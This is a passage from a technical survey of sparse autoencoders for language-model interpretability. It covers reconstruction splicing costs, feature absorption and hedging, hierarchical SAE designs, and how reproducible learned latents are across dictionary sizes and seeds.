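| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% |

The 2B model lost about a fifth of its MMLU performance above the 25% expected from guessing, while the 27B model lost less than 3%. But the 27B model lost about a tenth of its HellaSwag performance, so its small MMLU loss doesn't mean the SAE preserved everything.

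In *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Anders and Bloom tested GPT-2 on 1,000 passages from Lambada, where the model has to predict a specific word at the end of each passage. The original model got 26.6% right. Splicing in reconstructions lowered accuracy only a little at early layers but appreciably at late ones. Splicing at layers 10 and 11 gave about the same loss, but accuracy was worse at layer 11. The change in loss over a passage also had roughly the same distribution whether or not the spliced model got the answer right.

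The same study found that the SAEs, which were trained on 128-token passages, failed on longer ones. Later tokens activated far too many latents, the reconstructions became much worse, and the loss increase from splicing them into the model rose sharply, especially at early layers. Training on longer passages may well fix this, but measuring the loss increase only on short text would not have revealed the problem.

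*Line of Sight* (2025) reports an even sharper contrast in a model that takes images as well as text. Loss recovered was competitive with results for text-only models, and splicing in reconstructions at the image tokens alone reduced accuracy on visual questions only slightly. Splicing them in at all tokens reduced accuracy to near chance and left the model unable to respond coherently, probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on image captions with simple instructions, while the test used more complex multiple-choice questions.

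### Splicing at several layers

Tracing a computation from layer to layer requires SAEs at several layers at once. Chen and colleagues spliced Llama Scope SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B. The loss was 3.55 with three SAEs and 7.83 with seven. With five at a different set of layers, it was almost 10, which is worse than predicting each token from its overall frequency alone. Circuit researchers usually avoid this by adding the residual back at each layer as an error node.

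Accumulating errors are part of the problem. The first SAE distorts the activations that the second receives, so they differ from those the second was trained on. Anders and Bloom found that splicing in an SAE at an early layer of GPT-2 generally increased the reconstruction error of later SAEs and made more of their latents fire.

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, measured whether the costs simply add up. If $\Delta_S$ is the rise in loss from splicing at a set of layers $S$, their measure of interaction is

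$$\text{OI}(S) = \Delta_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta_{\{\ell\}}.$$

Splicing ordinary SAEs with few active latents into four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once reduced performance by much less than the sum of the four single-layer drops. This makes sense if the SAEs lose some of the same information, because the network can lose it only once. It also means that single-layer drops are poor predictors of the combined drop.

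Much of a later activation can be predicted from an earlier one, and Poduval and colleagues use this in their remedy. They fit a linear map plus a constant from one selected layer to the next and train the later SAE only on what the map doesn't predict. To reconstruct the later activation, they apply the map to the earlier reconstruction and add the later SAE's output.

In Gemma 2 9B, splicing in ordinary SAEs at four to seven layers raised the loss by 1.59 to 2.37 nats. ReSAEs raised it by 0.74 to 1.09 nats, less than half as much. In Pythia-1.4B, ReSAEs did better than ordinary SAEs with 160 or 320 active latents per layer but worse when the SAEs were very sparse. These gains came despite ReSAEs explaining less of the variance in Pythia's activations (78–86%, compared with 82–90%), which is further evidence that explained variance is a poor guide to what later layers use.

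However, the comparison favors ReSAEs, because an ordinary SAE reconstructs the last activation from only its own latents, while a ReSAE also uses latents from all the earlier selected layers. With seven layers and 160 latents per layer, a ReSAE can use up to 1,120 latents instead of 160.

Poduval and colleagues also report a "teacher-forced" test in which every SAE receives the clean activation. In this test, ReSAEs in Gemma raised the loss by only 0.03 to 0.06 nats. This shows how much damage comes from errors passing between layers, but the test is not a realistic measure of a multi-layer replacement. Each new reconstruction overwrites the residual stream, so with ordinary SAEs only the last reconstruction affects the output.

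### Training on the model's output

SAEs can be trained to reduce the loss increase from splicing. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) dropped the reconstruction term from the objective. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 to minimise the KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions, plus a penalty on the size of the latents. At the same $L_0$, the loss increase was less than 45% of that for ordinary SAEs. At layer 6, an end-to-end SAE needed 28 active latents per token to keep the increase to about 0.145 nats, compared with 69 for an ordinary SAE.

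This need not mean that the latents are closer to the network's features. Suppose later layers use only the sum of an activation's two coordinates. Splicing in an SAE that turns $(4, 0)$ into $(0, 4)$ then doesn't change the model's loss, even though the SAE has replaced one feature with another. Braun and colleagues saw signs of this with end-to-end SAEs. Activations in the layers after the SAE were much further from the originals than with an ordinary SAE, so the network was reaching similar predictions through different computations. End-to-end SAEs trained with different seeds also learned quite different latents.

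Braun and colleagues therefore tried a second version, which also penalises differences between the original and spliced activations at every later layer. This kept nearly all of the gain. The later activations were about as close to the originals as with an ordinary SAE, and the latents were similar across seeds. In automatic tests, the latents were at least as easy to interpret as ordinary ones. Braun and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it, but reply that an explanation which accounts for more of a network's performance is preferable. That is reasonable if the spliced network computes its output in the same way as the original, which is why their second version is more convincing.

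Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that a brief final stage of training gives most of this benefit. He trained SAEs in the ordinary way, then used a combination of KL divergence and squared error for only the last 25 million tokens, which reduced the added loss from splicing in the reconstruction by 20–50%. Small corrections placed after the SAE achieved about 60% of the gain. Combining them with the final training stage added little, so the two methods were probably fixing the same error.

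A small change to an SAE can reduce how much the model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction is spliced in. In one experiment, Karvonen restricted the update to each of the SAE's weight matrices to rank two, so every latent's direction could shift only within the same two-dimensional plane. This still achieved more than half of the gain. An adjustment that simple can't have replaced thousands of wrong latents with right ones.

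Tests of the latents themselves gave mixed results. After the extra training, single latents in ReLU SAEs were better at identifying labelled concepts, but the SAEs were worse at removing a misleading cue from a classifier. TopK SAEs showed smaller and less consistent changes. SAEs that Karvonen trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on several tests than ordinary SAEs given the brief extra training, even though splicing in their reconstructions raised the model's loss by a similar amount. He cautions that end-to-end training can't shuffle tokens from different texts, which may have hurt these SAEs, and that the tests may favour tidy latents over faithful ones.

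Lee and Heimersheim also expected end-to-end latents to have stronger effects on GPT-2's output. But when they pushed activations along the directions of latents that were inactive in the text, purely end-to-end latents had the weakest effects of the three kinds they compared.

Chen and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and adapted the language model to it by training small additions to the model's weights. This closed 30–55% of the gap in loss for single SAEs and cut the loss with seven SAEs in Llama from 7.83 to 2.78. The method is useful for getting a model that runs well on SAE latents, but it is a problem for studying what the original model represents, because it changes that model.

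### Averages and particular inputs

Nearly all of these results are averages. If splicing in the reconstruction raises the average loss by 0.08 nats, the correct token could be 8% less likely at every position, or about 3,000 times less likely at 1% of positions and unaffected at the rest.

The damage done by replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction varies from token to token. Gurnee compared single reconstructions with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the random points, but others did far more. The tokens most affected at one layer tended to be badly affected at other layers too, though he found no obvious pattern among them. When Chen and colleagues adapted a model to its SAE, the average loss fell, but the loss on 37% of tokens rose.

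Splicing errors can also help a model by accident. On some Lambada passages, GPT-2 gave the right answer only with the SAE spliced in. These cases offset harmful ones, so the average increase in loss can understate how often splicing changed the output. KL divergence avoids this cancellation because it is never negative.

The average increase in loss from splicing in a reconstruction can hide the omission of a rare concept. If deceptive text makes up one token in 10,000 and an SAE's omission raises the loss by 5 nats on each of those tokens, it adds only 0.0005 nats to the average. An auditor comparing two SAEs could pick the one that omits the concept because its average loss is 0.01 nats lower. Measuring the increase on deceptive text alone would reveal the damage, provided the auditor has examples and the concept affects predictions of the next few tokens. If the network represents a concept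 but does not use it in those predictions, the reconstruction can omit it without raising the loss.

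## Absorption: latents that stay silent when their concept is present

An SAE's reconstruction can preserve a concept even when the latent for that concept doesn't fire. Suppose the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on the word "short", but the latent for "short" does, and it points partly along the direction for S. The reconstruction then still contains the letter, so the network can still spell the word. Someone who looked only at the "starts with S" latent would conclude that the network didn't represent the letter. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found this case in a Gemma Scope SAE and named the problem absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

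### The first-letter test

First letters make a good test because the correct label for every word is known. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the activation at the new word and trained a linear probe on 80% of the words to predict the first letter from it, keeping the other 20% for testing. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder weights best matched the probe's direction and tested how well it identified words starting with that letter.

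Precision is the share of a latent's firings that fall on the right words, and recall is the share of the right words on which it fires. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Chanin and colleagues tested all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and none matched the probe's F1. When $L_0$ was low, the letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, so they missed many of the right words. When $L_0$ was high, they tended to have low precision and high recall.

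The "short" example comes from layer 3, in an SAE with an $L_0$ of 59. Its "starts with S" latent had an F1 of 0.81 and fired on most S-words, but not on "short". A latent for variants of "short" fired on that word instead. This latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

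To check that the network used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time, adding back the SAE's residual so that reconstruction error could not affect the result. They measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. After they took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, zeroing that latent no longer had a significant effect. The spelling therefore depended on the part of the latent that pointed towards S.

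They also tried to change the letter the model gave by zeroing the latent for the true letter and raising the latent for another one. This often worked with the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, but the edit completely changed the answer for some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would explain some of the failures, because zeroing the main latent removes nothing if another latent supplies the letter.

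### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" experiment into a metric. For each letter they first find the main latents, allowing more than one where, for instance, capital and lowercase L have separate latents. They then collect the words on which every main latent is silent but the probe is right, and estimate the effect of removing each active latent. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0 on the spelling measure. Then

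$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly as having the letter}}.$$

The metric probably undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several latents jointly represent the letter and cases where the main latent fires weakly instead of going silent. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention has moved the information about the letter from the word to the position where the model answers, so removing latents at the word has little effect.

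Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. It varied a lot between letters but showed no clear trend across layers. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports rates for more recent designs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 100 active. The rate was 27% for a TopK SAE and averaged 19% for Batch TopK SAEs, which share the allowance of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of giving each token the same number.

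Random testing is a poor way to find such gaps because the misses are concentrated on particular words. Suppose "short" makes up one in 1,000 of the S-words in a text collection. A random sample of 300 S-words has a 74% chance of omitting it. The latent could fire on all 300, which would put its average miss rate below 1%, and still miss "short" every time it appears.

### Why training favours absorption

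Let $w_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w_2$ the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. Every token of "short" has both features, so the relevant part of its activation is $w_1 + w_2$. A dictionary with a latent along each direction activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. An absorbing dictionary keeps the latent along $w_1$ for other S-words, but its second latent points along $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$. On "short", only this second latent fires, at strength $\sqrt{2}$:

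$$w_1 + w_2 = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{w_1 + w_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly. Now let $p_{10}$ be the share of tokens with only the first feature and $p_{11}$ the share with both. The expected total activation is

$$\text{separate: } p_{10} + 2p_{11}, \qquad \text{absorbing: } p_{10} + \sqrt{2}\,p_{11},$$

so absorption saves $(2 - \sqrt{2})\,p_{11} \approx 0.586\,p_{11}$. If the first feature occurs on 25% of tokens and the second on 5%, then $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$. The expected total falls from 0.300 to 0.271, a saving of about 10%. The average number of active latents falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Any positive penalty on the size of the latents therefore makes the absorbing dictionary score better.

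Jin and colleagues show that a partial move in this direction already pays. If the second latent points along $\alpha w_1 + w_2$, rescaled to length one, the total activation on a joint token is

$$(1 - \alpha) + \sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}.$$

This falls steadily from 2 at $\alpha = 0$ to 1.41 at $\alpha = 1$, so gradient descent can move all the way to full absorption. TopK has no size penalty, but it can still lead to absorption, because full absorption frees one of the $k$ places on every joint token and the SAE can use that place to reconstruct something else.

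Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic activations made from four perpendicular features, using the frequencies above. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. Absorption wouldn't have helped there, because the second feature usually occurred without the first, and a latent along $w_1 + w_2$ can't reconstruct $w_2$ alone. When they let the second feature occur only with the first, the SAE learned the absorbing solution. The first latent still pointed in exactly the right direction, but it didn't activate on a fifth of the tokens that had its feature.

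In real networks, the strengths of the two features probably vary, and a single latent can only represent them in a fixed ratio. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the first feature, its latent fired on joint tokens only as a small correction. At a feature strength of 1.00, the latent's value was 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the second feature was absent. The value on joint tokens fell to 0.12 at a strength of 0.90 and to zero at 0.75. It was also reduced, to 0.67, when the second feature occurred with the first only 95% of the time. Counting only values above a threshold would miss many of these tokens.

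### Why reconstruction scores don't detect it

Both dictionaries give the same $\hat{x}$, so FVU and splice cost don't detect absorption, just as they didn't detect the merged "French legal text" latent. If $\hat{x} = x$, a probe trained on the residual won't find the missing letter either. A probe trained on the reconstruction would find the letter but wouldn't show which latent supplied it.

Under TopK, absorption can even improve these scores, because it frees some of the $k$ active slots for other latents. Researchers who choose the SAE with the lowest FVU at a given $L_0$ may therefore be choosing one with more absorption.

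### Dictionaries that are too small

Smaller dictionaries have less absorption, but they have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. If an SAE has fewer latents than the network has features, and some of those features are correlated, it mixes parts of the correlated features into one latent. The reconstruction loss causes this, so removing the sparsity penalty wouldn't help.

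To see why, suppose an SAE has one latent, which fires at 1 whenever the first feature is present, and an offset $b$. The direction that minimises squared error is the average activation when the latent fires minus the average when it doesn't:

$$d = w_1 + \big[P(\text{second} \mid \text{first}) - P(\text{second} \mid \text{no first})\big]\, w_2.$$

If the features are independent, the bracket is zero and the latent points along $w_1$. In the "short" example, the bracket is $0.05/0.25 - 0 = 0.2$, so the latent points along $w_1 + 0.2\,w_2$. The added $w_2$ component lowers the expected squared error from 0.05 to 0.04. If the second feature is rarer when the first is present, the bracket is negative and the latent has a negative component along $w_2$.

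Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso studied hedging in toy models and in SAEs trained on language models, and found that it gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. They consider it almost certain that language-model SAEs have fewer latents than the model has features, and that the features are correlated. They suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons why SAEs consistently do worse than supervised methods. If they are right, no dictionary size avoids both hedging and absorption, because adding latents reduces hedging but gives specific latents more chances to absorb general ones.

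### The wrong number of active latents

Even with enough latents, an SAE can learn the wrong directions if too few are allowed to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an incorrect $L_0$ leads to incorrect features. Suppose two features, with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, each occur alone on 10% of tokens and together on 20%, always at strength 1. An SAE with two latents and $k = 2$ can give each feature its own latent and reconstruct everything. With $k = 1$, those same latents miss one feature on every joint token, for an expected squared error of 0.20. Pointing the second latent along $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ instead reconstructs the joint tokens exactly, but loses half the squared length when the second feature occurs alone. The error falls to 0.05, so training favors the merged latent over the correct one.

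Setting $k$ too high leaves room for groups of tilted latents whose sideways components cancel, like those Delisle and Tan found.

The first-letter results suggest that no single $L_0$ suits every concept. Chanin and colleagues found that the average F1 score across letters was highest at an $L_0$ of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half. Many individual letters did best at around 30–50, but rare ones such as Z did best at the lowest $L_0$ available. So an $L_0$ that works well for letter latents may not suit a latent for deception.

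### Training SAEs to respect hierarchies

Absorption comes from a hierarchy in which one feature implies another, and researchers have tried to build this hierarchy into training with several new designs. Bart Bussmann and others developed Matryoshka SAEs, which divide the latents into nested groups, from a small first group up to the full dictionary. Each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself. The smallest group has no room for a "short" latent, so its "starts with S" latent has to fire on "short" to reconstruct the letter.

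Jin and colleagues' method, C2R, instead adds a penalty that looks at many tokens at once. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s values across a batch. For each latent $i$ and the latent $j$ whose direction is most similar, the penalty is proportional to

$$\rho_{ij}^2 \left(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_j \rVert_2\right),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of their directions, or zero if that is negative. Take a batch with 20 tokens that have only the first feature and 5 that have both. The ordinary size penalty is proportional to 30 for the separate dictionary and 27.1 for the absorbing one. The sum of the norms reverses the order:

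$$\sqrt{25} + \sqrt{5} = 7.24 \qquad \text{against} \qquad \sqrt{20} + \sqrt{10} = 7.63.$$

The norms alone would not eliminate absorption. In this example their sum is lowest, at 7.07, when $\alpha = 1/3$, so the second latent would still contain some of $w_1$. The factor $\rho_{ij}^2$ corrects this because it is zero when the directions are perpendicular. This works well if the true features are perpendicular, but the penalty also pushes latents apart when their true features are similar. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions.

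They compared these designs on SAEs with 65,536 latents and 100 active. OrtSAE, which they also tested, penalises similar directions without using the norms. The first row gives averages over five seeds.

| Model and layer | Batch TopK | OrtSAE | C2R | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 19.1% | 8.2% | 6.6% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 10.9% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 14.7% | 9.8% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
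| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption except in Qwen3-8B, where even the Batch TopK rate was below 1%. That low rate could be due to the model, the layer or the metric. Doubling the amount of training text did not reduce absorption in TopK or Batch TopK SAEs, so longer training is unlikely to fix the problem.

The drop in reconstruction fidelity that Matryoshka SAEs are usually criticized for looks small and inconsistent. Jin and colleagues measured the KL divergence caused by splicing in the SAE's reconstruction, as a share of the divergence caused by deleting the activation. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was 4.0% for Matryoshka and 3.8% for Batch TopK, but at layer 20 Matryoshka did better. In Qwen3-8B, the divergence was 17% higher for Matryoshka than for Batch TopK and 14% higher for C2R, so C2R can also reduce fidelity. Doubling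 the strength of the C2R penalty in Gemma lowered absorption from 5.9% to 4.3% but increased the divergence by 29%.

Hedging may be a more serious problem. With the sizes Jin and colleagues used, the smallest group in a Matryoshka SAE has 2,048 latents and has to reconstruct the activation like a very narrow SAE. This is when correlated features get mixed. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used their analysis of hedging to propose an improved Matryoshka design.

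Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, impose the hierarchy directly by assigning most latents a parent and letting them fire only if that parent does. The latents form layers, and training requires each layer, together with the ones above it, to reconstruct the activation. Training also periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that need more children. Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs match or beat Matryoshka SAEs on absorption at many sizes, with competitive reconstruction.

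This rule prevents a child from completely silencing its assigned parent, but the parent may still fire very weakly. Each child also has only one parent. "Short" starts with S and is an adjective, so a "short" latent assigned to "starts with S" could still absorb "adjective".

The parent can also fire when it shouldn't. In one Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues found a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", whose apparent child fired on political words such as "Republican". The time latent was weakly active on those political words too. Strictly requiring the parent to fire whenever its child does may encourage this error, since training can meet the requirement by making the parent fire on unrelated words. Cao and colleagues therefore accept two latents as parent and child only if both latents' directions also point towards the child's concept, which they identify with a probe.

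### Whether to blame the latent or the probe

A probe is also an instrument, so a mismatch between a probe and a latent doesn't necessarily mean the latent is wrong. Shi and colleagues rank a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about features, because it shows only that a property can be read from the activation. The absorption metric partly addresses this by also requiring an intervention. It counts a word only when the probe detects the letter and removing another latent, whose direction partly aligns with the letter's, damages the spelling.

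A single latent may be unable to match some human concepts, but this doesn't explain why a latent fails on "short" when a linear probe correctly classifies it and the rest of the S-words. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that one ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else only if a flat boundary can. For example, if activations lie along a line at 1, 2 and 3 and the concept is present only at 2, no single threshold isolates it. A linear probe also draws a flat boundary, so when the probe classifies the words correctly, a latent with the same boundary could too.

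A better defence is that the network itself might store the concept in absorbed form, with a single direction for "short" that already includes whatever later layers use to spell it and no separate feature for the letter. On that word, a single direction and two separate features would give the same vector, $w_1 + w_2$. Chanin and colleagues ran their SAE experiments only on words that the probe had not seen in training, so the direction for S carries over from other words to new ones. This is some evidence for a shared feature, but it isn't conclusive, because separate directions for each word could have a common component that the probe picks up.

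This defence might show that the SAE didn't learn the wrong dictionary, but an inactive latent still wouldn't reliably indicate that the concept is absent. The network could use the letter while the latent labelled "starts with S" was inactive. Zhang and colleagues treat a latent's meaning as the set of inputs that activate it, so one could relabel this latent "starts with S, except 'short'" and say that it works perfectly. But an auditor would have to find the exceptions before writing that label, which takes a probe or labelled examples, and could use either to test for the concept directly.

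## Repeating the measurement with other dictionary sizes and seeds

A single SAE isn't enough to tell which latents depend on the researcher's settings or on chance, so researchers compare several SAEs trained on the same activations, much as Regnault tested thermometers by comparing them with each other. They have mostly varied the dictionary size and the seed.

### How latents split as the dictionary grows

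Bricken and colleagues found a latent that fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger SAE, three latents took its place: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary ASCII characters. This feature splitting does little harm to someone who knows to look for all three latents. But a researcher who asks whether the network treats base64 as a single category will reach a different answer with each SAE.

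Larger dictionaries also contain latents for things that smaller ones seem to miss, such as particular chemical elements. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to separate this new information from more detailed versions of what the smaller dictionary already captures.

Stitching adds latents from a large SAE to a small one, which is possible because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent. Suppose the activation is $(5, 2)$ and the small SAE returns $(5, 0)$, a squared error of 4. Adding a latent that contributes $(0, 2)$ reduces the error to zero. Adding one that contributes $(5, 0)$ instead counts the first coordinate twice and raises the error to 29. Latents that lower the error therefore add something the small SAE lacked, while latents that raise it repeat something the small SAE already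 has.

Leask and colleagues added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones, using eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 that had between 768 and 98,304 latents. A latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE predicted fairly well whether adding it would lower or raise the reconstruction error. Adding a latent usually lowered the error if this similarity was below about 0.7 and usually raised it otherwise. In two Gemma Scope SAEs the threshold was nearer 0.4, so it needs refitting for each model.

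Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest latents in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent fired, the smallest SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Adding all 657 latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. Some of a small SAE's residual is therefore information that its dictionary lacks.

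The remaining latents had to replace their counterparts instead of being added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a unit. They went from 768 latents to 12,288 in four steps by adding new latents and then swapping groups, and the average error fell along the way. The swaps mostly reduced the number of active latents.

### Latents made of other latents

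Some latents in the larger SAEs closely resembled several latents in a smaller one, which simple splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries merge features, as in the "French legal text" example. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active, even if the network has no feature for blue squares.

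To look for such mergers, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from about four of them. It rebuilt the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein from meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It rebuilt the direction of a latent for the Android operating system from meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. Given only descriptions of the meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

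The meta-latents also pointed in similar directions to the latents of an ordinary SAE of comparable size, which supports the idea that large SAEs build their latents from the latents of small ones. However, the training rule made the meta-SAE use about four parts per direction whether or not a direction had parts, and 45% of the variance was left unexplained. Evidence from decoder directions also can't rule out that the network has a genuine Einstein feature whose direction lies close to "scientist" and "German" because later layers need those facts.

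Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. Small SAEs are incomplete, because larger ones find information they missed. Many latents in large SAEs look like compounds, so those SAEs seem not to be atomic. A medium-sized SAE would have some of both problems, so Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size yields the network's own units, if any exist. They recommend trying several sizes for each task. They studied only two language models and no SAEs as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet, but the argument from sparsity should apply at least as strongly to SAEs of that size.

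### Changing only the seed

SAEs of different sizes learn different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested whether SAEs of the same size also differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, they trained SAEs on identical data in an identical order, so that only the starting weights differed.

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing their latents first. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs paired it with the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7.

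Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For Llama-3-8B, with 131,000 latents, the overlap was 30%. Most latents in the Pythia pair had either a close match or nothing similar in the other SAE, so near matches don't explain the limited overlap. Longer training increased the overlap. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it, so two of the standard ways to lower the FVU also make the dictionary less repeatable.

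Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it fired. Its assigned partner in the other run fired on stray characters inside words, and the similarity between them was 0.10. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs were easier to describe.

The sparsity rule strongly affects how many latents recur between runs. Leask and colleagues had found that 94% of latents recurred between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, but those SAEs used ReLU with a penalty on activation size, while Paulo and Belrose mainly used TopK. When Paulo and Belrose compared the designs on GPT-2, ReLU SAEs also overlapped more. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each latent the probability that another run would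 contain a latent with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. In their main experiment they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and on average a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

| SAE design (GPT-2, 16,384 latents) | $L_0$ | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
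|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with size penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Among SAEs with about 60 active latents, stability falls steadily as explained variance rises. Someone who picks an SAE by its reconstruction score may therefore get one of the less stable designs.

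### What counts as the same latent

These percentages depend heavily on the matching rule. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens, for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. For a Batch TopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, but only 2.2% also passed the 0.7 threshold.

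The stricter number is closer to what most people mean by finding the same feature. In one moderately similar pair (0.4 to 0.6) from Ghosh and colleagues, one latent's description was about medical topics, particularly cancer, and the other's was about mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents fired on comparative adjectives.

Matching latents by direction can also mislead. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of similarity: whether two latents point the same way, fire on the same inputs, and change the network's output in the same way when removed. They prove that two latents can match completely in direction and not at all in firing, or the reverse, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. For instance, a latent for French novels and a latent for French news could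 both point along "French" but never fire together. If two features always occur together, their latents can be perpendicular and still fire on exactly the same tokens.

Splitting also causes a problem for one-to-one matching. Suppose three latents in a second SAE divide up the firings of one latent in the first, each taking an equal share of its squared activation. The original latent's firing similarity with each of them is then $\sqrt{1/3} \approx 0.58$. With a threshold of 0.7, it would count as lost, even though one of the three fires whenever it does. Suvorikova and colleagues instead allow each latent's weight to be divided among several counterparts, so in an idealised case like this one each gets a third. Their method compares whole dictionaries more fairly, but it still requires choosing which kind of similarity to use.

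### Reconstruction settles long before the dictionary does

Even unrelated dictionaries have some similarity by chance, because each latent is matched to the closest of thousands in the other dictionary. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. This is far below the matching threshold of 0.7, so chance hardly affects counts of matched latents, but it does affect average similarities, especially in smaller networks.

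Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared the average similarity between dictionaries trained from different seeds with this random baseline. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction had stopped improving by the 20th pass through the data, but the dictionaries were no more similar than random ones. Their similarity then rose for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, about 2.4 times the random value. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same pattern when researchers reuse a limited store of activations. Reconstruction appeared to have stopped improving while the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5% of the random baseline.

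A flat loss curve is therefore no evidence that retraining would produce the same dictionary. Training for longer helps, but it hasn't removed the problem in experiments so far. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%.

### When subspaces recur but latents don't

Two dictionaries can describe the same part of the activation space with different latents. In a four-dimensional subspace, one SAE could have latents along the four axes and their opposites. Another could use

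$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1), \quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1), \quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

and their opposites. Either set can rebuild every point in the subspace exactly, yet no latent in one has a similarity above 0.5 with any latent in the other. Every latent would count as unmatched.

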